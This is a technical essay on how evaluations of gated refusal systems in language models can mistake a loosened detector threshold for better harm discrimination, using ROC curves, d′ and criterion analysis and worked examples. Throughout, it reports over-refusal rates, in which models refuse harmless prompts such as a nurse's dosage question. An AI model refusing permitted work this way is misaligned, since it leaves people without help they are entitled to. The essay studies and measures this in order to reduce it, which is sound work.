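# Threshold Confounds in Gated Refusal Systems: When a Drop in Over-Refusal Comes from a Looser Gate

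## How a gated refusal system decides and how its errors are counted

A gated refusal system is a language model with a harm detector attached. The detector scores each prompt, and when the score reaches a preset threshold, the system refuses or pushes the model towards refusing. Below the threshold, the model responds as it would without the detector. The detector and its threshold together make up the gate. Developers build such systems because a model can err by helping people do harm or by refusing legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. The second error is called over-refusal, and reducing it is the goal of much recent work.

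After a change, a system may refuse fewer harmless prompts because it has become better at telling them from harmful ones. Over-refusal may also drop because the gate fires less often on all prompts, including harmful ones, which the developer could have achieved by just adjusting the threshold. An evaluation that cannot distinguish these two cases has a threshold confound.

### The path of one prompt

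*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) describes one of the simplest kinds of gate. Its detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of harm from the model's internal activations on the prompt. The probe runs once, before the model starts its reply. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system pushes the reply towards a refusal by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations throughout the reply, a technique known as activation steering. Otherwise, the model runs unmodified. The system checks only once because whatever the model writes after a flagged prompt also scores as harmful, so a gate that checked every token would keep retriggering itself.

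Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a cruder system, with the same detector and threshold, that refuses every flagged prompt with a canned reply. Across the two systems, a prompt can therefore get a canned reply, a steered reply or an ordinary reply. The canned reply always counts as a refusal. A steered reply usually does, though steering can fail, and an ordinary reply may also be a refusal because the underlying model has its own safety training.

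Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the gated form of steering, CAST for short. Their difficulty was that a refusal vector works too well. Hermes 2 Pro, one of the open models they tested, refused 19.3% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones when left alone. With the vector always on it refused 98.0% and 91.8%, which makes for a very safe and quite useless model. With a gate in front of the vector the figures were 83.3% and 2.4%. The rule is

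h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here h is the model's hidden state at some layer (its activations there, as a list of numbers), v is the refusal vector, and α is its strength. The condition vector c is a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ, proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between h and proj_c h. The step function f is 1 when the similarity is on the side of a threshold θ that triggers the gate and 0 otherwise, so the gate adds either the whole refusal vector or nothing.

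Lee and colleagues chose θ with a grid search, which tried combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction (fire above θ or below it) on the training prompts and kept the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. The best combination was layer 7, firing below 0.048, for Hermes 2 Pro and layer 2, firing above 0.558, for Zephyr Beta. A threshold value is therefore meaningful only for the model it came from. Maximizing F1 also doesn't hold either kind of error at a target rate, so the share of harmful prompts the gate catches can change when the search is rerun with a different model or different training prompts.

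Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, do without the search. They sort a set of harmful prompts by whether the unsteered model refuses or answers them, and subtract the mean activations of the second group from those of the first. This gives a refusal vector v_l for each layer l. A new prompt x then gets the score

s(x) = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_l(x), v_l)

which is the cosine between its activations and the refusal vector, averaged over all L layers. If the score is positive the gate fires; at zero or below the model runs unchanged. Zero needs no tuning, because it is simply where a cosine changes sign. Once the gate has fired, the system pushes the reply towards refusal at the start and lets that push fade, while a second push, towards an explanation and a safe alternative, grows stronger.

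This score measures refusal directly and harm only indirectly. By construction, a harmful prompt that the model would have answered tends to score low, so the gate can be expected to fire mainly where the model was about to refuse anyway. The refusal rates are consistent with this, since ALTSTEER changed Llama-3.1-8B's rate by at most 1.2 percentage points on four sets of harmful prompts. The content of the replies changed much more, and safe alternatives became far more common.

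Kwon and colleagues also reran CAST's grid search for Llama-3.1, and the resulting gate fired on many ordinary math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST, compared with 74.3% under ALTSTEER. Kwon and colleagues have a competing method, so their run may not show CAST at its best. Still, a threshold that separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions evidently doesn't always separate them from math problems.

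### Which way is looser?

Loosening a gate here means moving its threshold so that the system refuses fewer prompts. When higher scores mean more harm, this means raising the threshold. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) give a clear early example in *Refusal Tokens*. They trained a model to begin every refusal with a special marker, and let it emit the marker only when the marker's probability exceeded a chosen value T. Raising T makes the model refuse less, without retraining. As they varied T, correct and mistaken refusals rose and fell together.

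Lowering the threshold, rather than raising it, loosens a gate that fires below its threshold, like the one on Hermes 2 Pro. The direction also reverses when the gate triggers the *suppression* of refusal. Lee and colleagues built gates of this kind too, which subtract the refusal vector on chosen categories of prompt instead of adding it. When such a gate fires less often, the system refuses more often. Readers therefore can't tell from "we raised the threshold" alone whether the system became stricter.

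### Counting the errors

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags, or that the system refuses; one has to say which. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the gate flags. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the whole system refuses, whatever part of it caused the refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) writes this last quantity as an average over a set X of harmless prompts:

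over-refusal rate = (1/|X|) · Σ D(M(x))

where M(x) is the system's response to prompt x, and D is 1 if the response counts as a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. FPR and over-refusal come apart because the model can refuse by itself: on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model wrote refusals to a further 6.2%, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026).

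Measured over-refusal rates depend heavily on D, so two rates are comparable only if the same D produced both. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, D compares the opening of a response with a list of stock refusals and counts a match when their similarity exceeds 0.6, so this threshold also affects the count. Matching on openings can overcount or undercount refusals. Over the full range of prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study, including harmful ones, a search for refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational tone.

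An operating point is a gate's TPR and FPR at one threshold. Kwon and colleagues tested ALTSTEER's gate at a threshold of zero and at two settings on either side, and reported precision, recall (which is the TPR) and accuracy for each. They did not report FPR, but it can be calculated for Qwen2.5-7B. At −0.2 the gate flags every prompt, so its precision of 39.4% is the harmful share of the test set. That share, combined with the precision and recall at any other threshold, gives the FPR there.

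| Threshold | TPR of the gate | Precision | FPR of the gate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 39.4% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 96.7% | 41.1% | about 90% |
| 0 | 80.6% | 98.9% | about 0.6% |
| +0.1 | 59.3% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| +0.2 | 1.0% | 100% | about 0% |

From top to bottom of the table, the gate gets looser and both rates fall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The five rows are points on the same ROC curve because they all use the same detector. A threshold of zero had the best accuracy and F1 of the five settings on both Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, though Kwon and colleagues stop short of calling it the best threshold in general. That caution seems right, because the FPR drops from about 90% to under 1% between −0.1 and 0, and the test includes no thresholds between those two. The table therefore can't show, even roughly,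 what share of harmless prompts the gate would flag if it were set to catch 90% of harmful ones.

A new detector has a new ROC curve. Kwon and colleagues also tried a score from the model's last layer alone. On Qwen2.5 it caught 85.4% of harmful prompts, with an FPR of about 1.8% by the same arithmetic, compared with 80.6% and 0.6% for the average over all layers. The last-layer score may be a better detector, or it may be about as good but set to flag more prompts, and a single point from each curve isn't enough to tell. They preferred the all-layer score because it raised fewer false alarms, which is a sensible reason to prefer an operating point but little evidence about the curve.

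The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUROC depends only on the scores and not on the threshold, loosening a gate doesn't change it, and it doesn't show where a deployed gate's threshold is set.

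### Discriminability and criterion

Often an evaluator has no scores to sweep and sees only which prompts the system refused. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and later became a standard tool of experimental psychology, turns one such operating point into two numbers. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply them to refusals:

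d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

H is the hit rate, here the share of harmful prompts that the system refuses. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. For a gate on its own, H is the gate's TPR and FA is its FPR. The function z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

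The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discriminability, which is how well the system separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means the system cannot separate them. The second number, c, is the criterion, which measures the system's general readiness to refuse. It is 0 when the share of harmful prompts the system fails to refuse equals the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

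The sign of c confuses people because a *lower* c means a system is readier to refuse, so loosening a gate raises c. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) applies the same formulas to models' forecasts of their own refusals, where a negative c means a lean towards forecasting a refusal. The terminology is also confusing because writers on signal detection call a low criterion "liberal", meaning quick to say yes. When yes stands for refusing, they would therefore call a strict system liberal.

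Both formulas can't be used at rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. The standard correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth use, adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. A system that refuses all 100 harmful prompts then has a hit rate of 100.5/101, or about 99.5%.

Under the equal-spread assumption a single operating point fixes the entire curve:

H = Φ(z(FA) + d′)

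AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that their curves are fits, each made from a single point, and do not come from moving a threshold. Such a fit can be badly wrong. For ALTSTEER's gate on Qwen2.5, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.6 from the rates at a threshold of −0.1 and about 3.4 from the rates at zero. The detector is the same at both thresholds, so d′ would also be the same if the formula's assumption held. On a real gate, then, a higher d′ computed from one point before a change and one point after it may be the result of a moved threshold.

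### A running example

An invented gate illustrates the arithmetic, and its numbers don't describe any actual system. Scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0, and scores for harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The gate flags every prompt that scores at or above its threshold, and the system refuses every flagged prompt. The underlying model never refuses on its own, so the over-refusal rate equals the gate's false positive rate (FPR).

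A threshold of 0.355 lies 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so Φ(1.645), or 95%, of harmful prompts score at or above it. It also lies 0.355 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so 1 − Φ(0.355), or 36.1%, of harmless prompts score at or above it too. Out of 1,000 prompts of each kind, the gate refuses 950 harmful prompts and 361 harmless ones, and lets 50 harmful prompts through.

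Discriminability is d′ = 1.645 − (−0.355) = 2, which matches the distance between the two means. The criterion is c = −(1.645 − 0.355)/2 = −0.645, negative because the threshold is well to the refusing side of the midpoint between the means. Moving the threshold up to that midpoint, at 1, raises c to 0 and gives a TPR of 84.1% and an FPR of 15.9%, while d′ stays at 2 and the AUROC at 0.92. A d′ of this order of magnitude is plausible. Gupta and Tanwisuth found averages of about 2.4 across 13 models, although they measured the refusals of whole models rather than those of a separate gate.

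Suppose someone retrains the detector, or edits the model whose activations it reads, and the over-refusal rate falls well below 36.1%. A better detector could produce this drop while still catching 95% of the harmful prompts. The old detector with a higher threshold could also produce it, by letting more harmful prompts through. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether the ROC curve moved or only the operating point on it.

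## The case that a shifted threshold explains the reduction

On this view, most drops in over-refusal happen because the system has become less likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless, not because its detector has improved.

Such a drop can look convincing in the running example. Suppose an intervention lowers the score of every harmful and harmless prompt by 0.363, and the developer leaves the threshold at 0.355. Harmful scores now average 1.637 and harmless ones average −0.363.

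| | Threshold | TPR of the gate | FPR of the gate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.355 | 95% | 36.1% | 2 | −0.645 |
| After, threshold unchanged | 0.355 | 90% | 23.6% | 2 | −0.282 |
| After, threshold lowered by 0.363 | −0.008 | 95% | 36.1% | 2 | −0.645 |

With the threshold unchanged, the gate refuses 236 of 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 361, and a developer who measures only over-refusal can report that it fell by about a third. But the gate now also lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 50. If the developer lowers the threshold until the gate again catches 95% of harmful prompts, it also refuses the same 361 harmless prompts as before, because the intervention didn't change the order of any two scores.

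A uniform drop in scores isn't far-fetched. A linear probe computes w · h + b from a prompt's activations h, where w and b are fixed numbers from its training. If an intervention adds the same vector u to the activations that the probe reads on every prompt, the new score is

w · (h + u) + b = (w · h + b) + w · u

The last term is the same for every prompt, so it shifts all scores equally and leaves the ROC curve unchanged. Real interventions rarely produce only a uniform shift, because a model's later layers respond to a change differently across prompts. But some shared shift is likely whenever something changes upstream of the detector, such as when a developer updates the model and keeps the old probe.

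The shift may still be a good idea, even though it doesn't make the detector better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On a service that receives 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one, the shift in the example prevents about 250 false refusals for each extra harmful prompt it lets through, and many developers would accept that trade.

### What system prompts change

There is little direct evidence on gates, so proponents of this view rely mostly on experiments with whole models. In the broadest of these, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts were divided into eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the most detailed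 ones added what to do in doubtful cases.

They calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity, and estimated how strongly each factor affected both measures. The statistic they used, partial η², is the variation a factor accounts for, divided by that variation plus the variation no factor accounts for. It ranges from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
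|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |

The average criterion was 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.553 under prompts that put answering first, and the difference had the same sign in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the study's average, a criterion of 0.302 means refusing 81.5% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones, while 0.553 means refusing 74.1% and 4.0%. These rates are converted from averages, and no model produced them exactly. They still suggest that a developer who switched from refusing-first to answering-first prompts could cut over-refusal by 40% without any gain in discriminability, and that the model would fail to refuse 40% more harmful requests.

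The result for clarity is the more surprising one. From the vaguest prompts to the most detailed, average d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35, 2.41), so spelling out what to refuse did little to help the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Meanwhile, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, meaning the models became more inclined to refuse, even though many of the detailed prompts explicitly told them to answer safe requests.

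Prompts did have some effect on discriminability. Average d′ was 2.46 under the answer-first prompts, compared with 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence and 2.28 under those that stressed clarification. Most other pairs of prompt families didn't differ significantly, and the direction of the differences varied from model to model. The large differences in d′ between models, shown in the bottom row of the table, limit the argument more seriously. A developer who replaces or retrains the model may well change its discriminability, and an experiment on system prompts can't rule that out.

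The samples for the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are very small. The ten open-weight models answered 850 requests, 600 of them harmful, but cost limited the proprietary models to between 28 and 30. All 13 models shared only eight harmful requests. If a model refuses seven of those eight every time, its behaviour on the eighth can change its d′ for one combination of family and clarity by about 1, several times the differences between families. The estimates for the three proprietary models therefore mean little individually, but the main finding doesn't depend on them. Without these models, partial η² for prompt family is 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′, and partial η² for clarity is 0.260 for c and 0.002 for d′.

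The study counts any reply to a harmful request that isn't a refusal as a miss, even if it is a clarifying question or an offer of a safe alternative. About a third of all replies were clarifying questions. The labels for safe alternatives are also unreliable. In a check of 105 replies, the automated judge agreed with a human rater on 18 of the 21 that the rater considered refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help. So the study is good evidence that prompts change how readily models refuse, but weaker evidence that the models with fewer refusals gave more harmful help.

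### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a different decision, namely whether a model should use a tool. Their work matters here because they tried to move the criterion and discriminability (which they call sensitivity) separately. For this they built a set of questions with answers that follow from a rule. A room is very dry, say, and someone wants to use a humidifier: is that wise? The evidence for using the tool is

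ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

where v is the state of the room, with 0 as normal, δ is the direction in which the tool pushes it, and μ is how far. For a room at −2 and a humidifier that adds 2, ΔU is +2 and the right answer is yes. For a room that is already at +3, the same humidifier gives −2 and the right answer is no. Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's answers with the curve

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

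where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The slope a is the model's sensitivity, and τ, the point at which it says yes half the time, is its criterion. A positive τ means that the model says yes less often than the rule warrants. Because the slope comes from questions with many different amounts of evidence, this method doesn't infer sensitivity from one operating point.

In one experiment, four models were steered towards saying yes, and an unsteered copy of each was then trained to imitate the steered one. In another, the same models were trained on the correct answers. All results are for the half of the questions not used in training.

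| Model | a at the start | a after imitation | a after correct answers | τ at the start | τ after imitation | τ after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

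Imitation moved every model's criterion towards yes, although Gemma's shift fell just short of significance. It didn't significantly change any model's sensitivity, and random vectors of the same size moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. We would expect this pattern if the threshold had moved.

However, a non-significant change in sensitivity does not establish that sensitivity stayed the same. A separate test bounded the change within 0.12 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma, but it was inconclusive for the other two models, and Mistral's estimated sensitivity fell by 0.17. Dong and colleagues also chose each steering strength from among those that left sensitivity roughly intact, so the experiment shows that a criterion *can* move alone but provides little evidence of how often a developer's steering would have that effect.

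They made a similar choice when steering five models on When2Call, a benchmark of when to call a tool, and considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Steering raised Mistral's tool-call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its c from +0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The other four models changed less, and on Qwen3.5-27B the steering vector did no better than random ones.

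On benchmarks with fixed answer words, the study also tested adding a constant to the model's score for one of those words. With the constant tuned on fifty labelled examples, this did as well as steering on 19 of 20 model-benchmark pairs. Adding a constant is about as close to moving a threshold as an intervention can get, so this result is probably the study's best support for the threshold explanation.

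The criterion can also reflect other things, such as a preference for a particular word. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift from imitation changed sign, which means the models had largely learned to prefer "yes". But some of the shift carried over to benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. For refusals, a change in stock phrases, or in what the judge counts as a refusal, may similarly look like a change in willingness to refuse.

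Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity (d′) in all four models by about 0.5 to 1.2, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. This rules out the extreme version of the shifted-threshold view, that every intervention only moves the threshold. The criterion also moved towards zero, partly because τ closely tracks c divided by d′, which shrinks as d′ grows. Someone who favours the shifted-threshold view can still point out that the improvement was limited to the kind of question the models had trained on. On other benchmarks, d′ and c rose in some cases and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of a similar size.

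### Turning a refusal vector up and down

Steering towards refusal itself gives a more relevant test, though again without a gate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal vectors from different kinds of requests, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and requests with missing information. The vectors point in quite different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet each acts as what Joad and colleagues call a single control knob, and turning it up makes the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

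They tested each vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, two of the vectors gave these results:

| Vector learned from | Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for professional advice | 10 | 94% | 29% |
| | 30 | 98% | 82% |
| | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with missing information | 10 | 94% | 20% |
| | 30 | 92% | 38% |
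| | 60 | 94% | 47% |

Suppose a developer replaces the professional-advice vector with the missing-information vector, both at strength 30. Over-refusal falls from 82% to 38%, and refusals of harmful prompts fall by six points. The developer would be wrong to conclude from this that the new vector is much better, because the old vector at strength 10 would have refused 94% of harmful prompts and only 29% of harmless ones, beating the new vector at strength 30 on both counts. When both vectors are at strength 10, each refuses 94% of harmful prompts, and the gap in over-refusal is 9 points instead of 44. With 100 harmless prompts, a 9-point gap could easily be noise.

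So most of the apparent gain in this comparison comes from a poor setting of the old system. This doesn't show that steering strength works like a threshold, because the rates above don't lie on one equal-spread curve. Between strengths 10 and 30, d′ calculated from the refusal rates falls for all 11 vectors. For the professional-advice vector, it falls from about 2.1 to 1.1. Strong steering seems to obscure the model's distinction between the two kinds of prompt. Turning down an overly strong vector may therefore both reduce over-refusal and help the model's refusals distinguish those prompts better, whereas shifting a threshold can do only the first.

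The change from steering strength 0 to 10 fits the threshold explanation even less well. By design, the unsteered Gemma refused half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones. At strength 10, it refused 89% to 97% of the harmful prompts and only 20% to 29% of the harmless ones, depending on the vector. Both kinds of error fell, which cannot result from moving the threshold along a single curve.

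The construction of the test set probably explains part of this improvement. Half of its prompts were chosen because the unsteered model got them wrong, and prompts chosen this way tend to have better results on a second try, even without an intervention. Llama-3-8B's behavior is consistent with this: at a steering strength of zero, it refused 44% of harmful prompts and only 26% of harmless ones, although the design calls for 50% of each. Measuring how much of Gemma's improvement came from the vector would require a fresh set of prompts.

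### A precedent from police line-ups

Psychologists have had much the same argument about eyewitness line-ups. In a simultaneous line-up, a witness sees the suspect and several fillers, people the police know are innocent, all at once. In a sequential line-up, the witness sees them one at a time. Sequential line-ups long appeared to protect innocent suspects better because they often had a higher diagnosticity ratio, which is the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they identify innocent ones.

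As *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (2023) explains, that ratio confounds a witness's ability to recognise the culprit with a general readiness to pick someone. A procedure that only makes witnesses more reluctant to choose can therefore improve the ratio. Similarly, in the running example, the ratio of TPR to FPR rises from 2.6 before the shift to 3.8 after it, with the same detector.

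Mickes and colleagues were the first to compare the two formats with ROC curves. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) reports that their laboratory study unexpectedly favoured the simultaneous line-up. Later laboratory studies haven't always found that advantage, but any significant differences they have found have also favoured simultaneous line-ups. On this evidence, much of the apparent superiority of sequential line-ups came from witnesses being more cautious, and the sequential format may have made them somewhat worse at telling culprits from innocent suspects.

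Wells, Smalarz and Smith objected to ROC analysis in a related dispute about showups, in which the witness sees only the suspect. As *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (2017) recounts, they pointed out that a witness at a line-up has three options (the suspect, a filler or nobody), while ROC analysis allows for only two. Fillers may draw mistaken choices away from an innocent suspect, so a line-up could produce fewer false identifications than a showup even if witnesses discriminated no better. Lampinen argued that the number of people in a line-up could itself distort estimates of accuracy. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* (2016) replied with simulations. The curves were very unlikely to favour either procedure when witnesses discriminated equally well in both, but they could detect a real difference when there was one.

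The complaint about three options also applies to language models. When a model answers a harmful request with a safe alternative, an analysis of refusals counts that answer as a miss, as in the study of system prompts.

### How far to trust d′

The shifted-threshold explanation requires evidence both that c rose and that d′ did not change. A rise in c isn't enough, because a real improvement can also raise it. For example, if an intervention lowers the scores of harmless prompts by 0.4 and leaves those of harmful prompts alone, c rises by 0.2, but d′ also rises by 0.4. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore depends on a reliable d′, but on ALTSTEER's gate d′ changed with the threshold because the equal-spread assumption failed.

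A second invented gate shows how this happens. Harmless scores again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful scores have a mean of 2 but a standard deviation of 1.5, as might happen if some harmful prompts are blatant and others subtle. The developer changes only the threshold, from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Threshold | TPR of the gate | FPR of the gate | d′ from this point | AUROC implied by that d′ |
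|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 30.9% | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 63.1% | 6.7% | 1.83 | 0.90 |

The detector is the same in both rows, and its true AUROC is 0.87. But an evaluator who calculated d′ before and after would conclude that the gate had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The spurious rise of 0.33 in d′ is larger than the widest gap (0.21) between the average d′ values that Gupta and Tanwisuth report for their prompt families.

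The size of the error follows from the definitions. If harmful scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, and harmless ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then at a threshold t

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = (μ − t)/s + t = μ/s + t(1 − 1/s)

When s is 1, the last term is zero and d′ doesn't depend on the threshold. When s is above 1, loosening the gate raises d′, so a pure threshold shift looks like a better detector. When s is below 1, loosening the gate lowers d′, which can hide a real improvement. For example, at an s of 0.75, raising the threshold by 1 lowers d′ by a third of a point, which would cancel a real gain of that size. A flat d′ therefore doesn't prove that only the threshold moved.

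Unequal spread does not appear to explain the differences in d′ between system prompts. If it did, and the imbalance were the same throughout, d′ should move with c in a consistent direction. But the answer-first prompts had the highest c and a relatively high d′, while greater clarity lowered c and left d′ level or slightly higher. This check is rough, because opposite errors in different models could cancel out in averages over 13 models. The large and consistent movement in c would be hard to explain away, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ is weak evidence in either direction.

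An evaluator with data from at least two thresholds can relax the assumption by plotting z(H) against z(FA). If the scores are normally distributed, the slope of the line is 1/s. In the example the slope is two thirds, which gives the correct s of 1.5. Even then, Wixted and Mickes (2018) note in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* that the area under an ROC curve and d′ can rank two conditions differently, so a policymaker choosing between line-up formats has to decide which measure to follow. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, argue that settling such disputes requires explicit models of how witnesses decide in each format, and they built models that estimate discriminability and response bias separately.

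Evaluators of gates have an advantage over psychologists here, because a gate gives every prompt a score, so they can move the threshold and count the prompts that trip the gate. For the gate with unequal spreads, a TPR of 95% requires a threshold of −0.47, at which 68% of harmless prompts trip the gate. That figure is the same whether the developer had set the threshold to 0.5 or to 1.5, so comparing the two settings at a fixed TPR correctly shows no improvement. This comparison requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

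## The case that the intervention improved discrimination

The opposing view is that a higher threshold often comes with a better detector, and that raising the threshold lets users benefit from the improvement. When a detector separates harmful from harmless prompts more widely, the developer can raise the threshold without letting more harmful prompts through.

In the running example, suppose that retraining the detector raises the mean score of harmful prompts from 2 to 2.5 and leaves harmless scores as they were. The developer then raises the threshold from 0.355 to 0.855. Since either change could also happen alone, there are four combinations:

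| Detector | Threshold | TPR of the gate | FPR of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.355 | 95% | 36.1% |
| Old | 0.855 | 87.4% | 19.6% |
| New | 0.355 | 98.4% | 36.1% |
| New | 0.855 | 95% | 19.6% |

At the old threshold, the new detector flags as many harmless prompts as the old one. Raising the threshold cuts that number from 361 to 196 per 1,000 with either detector, so arithmetically the threshold accounts for the whole fall in FPR. The criterion c also rises, from −0.645 to −0.395, as expected under the shifted-threshold view.

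But only the new detector reaches a TPR of 95% at this threshold. At 0.855, the old detector would let through 126 of 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 50, and to catch 95% of them it would have to keep refusing 36.1% of harmless ones. The developer could also have chosen a different threshold without changing how well the new detector discriminates. Leaving the threshold alone would have used the whole improvement to catch more harmful prompts, and a threshold of 0.6 would have split it between that and refusing fewer harmless ones, with a TPR of 97.1% and an FPR of 27.4%.

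Real detectors can differ in discrimination. Bosco and Srinivasan report one that flags 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than another at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Dong and colleagues' tool-use experiments showed that training can raise sensitivity.

### Dividing the credit

A developer may still want to know how much of the change came from the detector and how much from the threshold. Making one change at a time and recording the effect of each gives a split that, for TPR, depends on the order. If the threshold moves first, TPR falls by 7.6 points and the new detector then restores them. If the detector changes first, it adds 3.4 points and the new threshold then removes them. The detector therefore contributes either 7.6 or 3.4 points, although both orders start and finish with the same systems.

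*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same difficulty in bank forecasting, where each step-by-step account adds up exactly but a different order can give each input a materially different share. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) states that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each contribution over all possible orders. Two changes have two possible orders, and averaging over them would make the new detector's share of the TPR change 5.5 points.

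Averaging doesn't remove a second problem, which is that the split also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the new detector subtracts 0.5 from every score it reports, and the developer subtracts 0.5 from its threshold too. Every prompt gets the same decision as before, but the threshold is now 0.355, exactly where the old one was. Since the threshold hasn't moved, the whole fall in FPR now belongs to the detector. Other scales give other answers, even after averaging over both orders:

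| Scores reported by the new detector | New threshold | Average effect of the threshold on FPR | Average effect of the detector on FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they were | 0.855 | −16.5 points | 0 |
| Reduced by 0.25 | 0.605 | −8.25 points | −8.25 points |
| Reduced by 0.5 | 0.355 | 0 | −16.5 points |
| Doubled | 1.71 | −27.5 points | +11.0 points |

All four rows describe the same gate making the same decisions, but in the last row the better detector appears to *increase* FPR by 11 points.

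Economists have a related problem when they split a gap between two groups, such as a difference in average pay, into a part that the groups' characteristics explain and a part that they don't. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the conclusion can reverse when the analyst switches the reference group. With two reference groups, the Shapley value is the average of the two answers, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the two answers agreed.

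FPR at a matched TPR avoids both problems. Let S be a prompt's score, t the threshold and h any strictly increasing function, such as subtracting 0.5 or doubling. Then

P(h(S) > h(t)) = P(S > t)

for harmful and harmless prompts alike. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) uses this identity to prove that rescaled scores have the same ROC curve as the originals. If t catches 95% of harmful prompts on the original scale, h(t) catches the same prompts on the new one and flags the same harmless prompts too. An evaluator could even rescale the old and new detectors differently, and the comparison at 95% would still be 36.1% against 19.6%. The function does have to be *strictly* increasing. Rounding scores to whole numbers, for example, creates ties and can change the rates.

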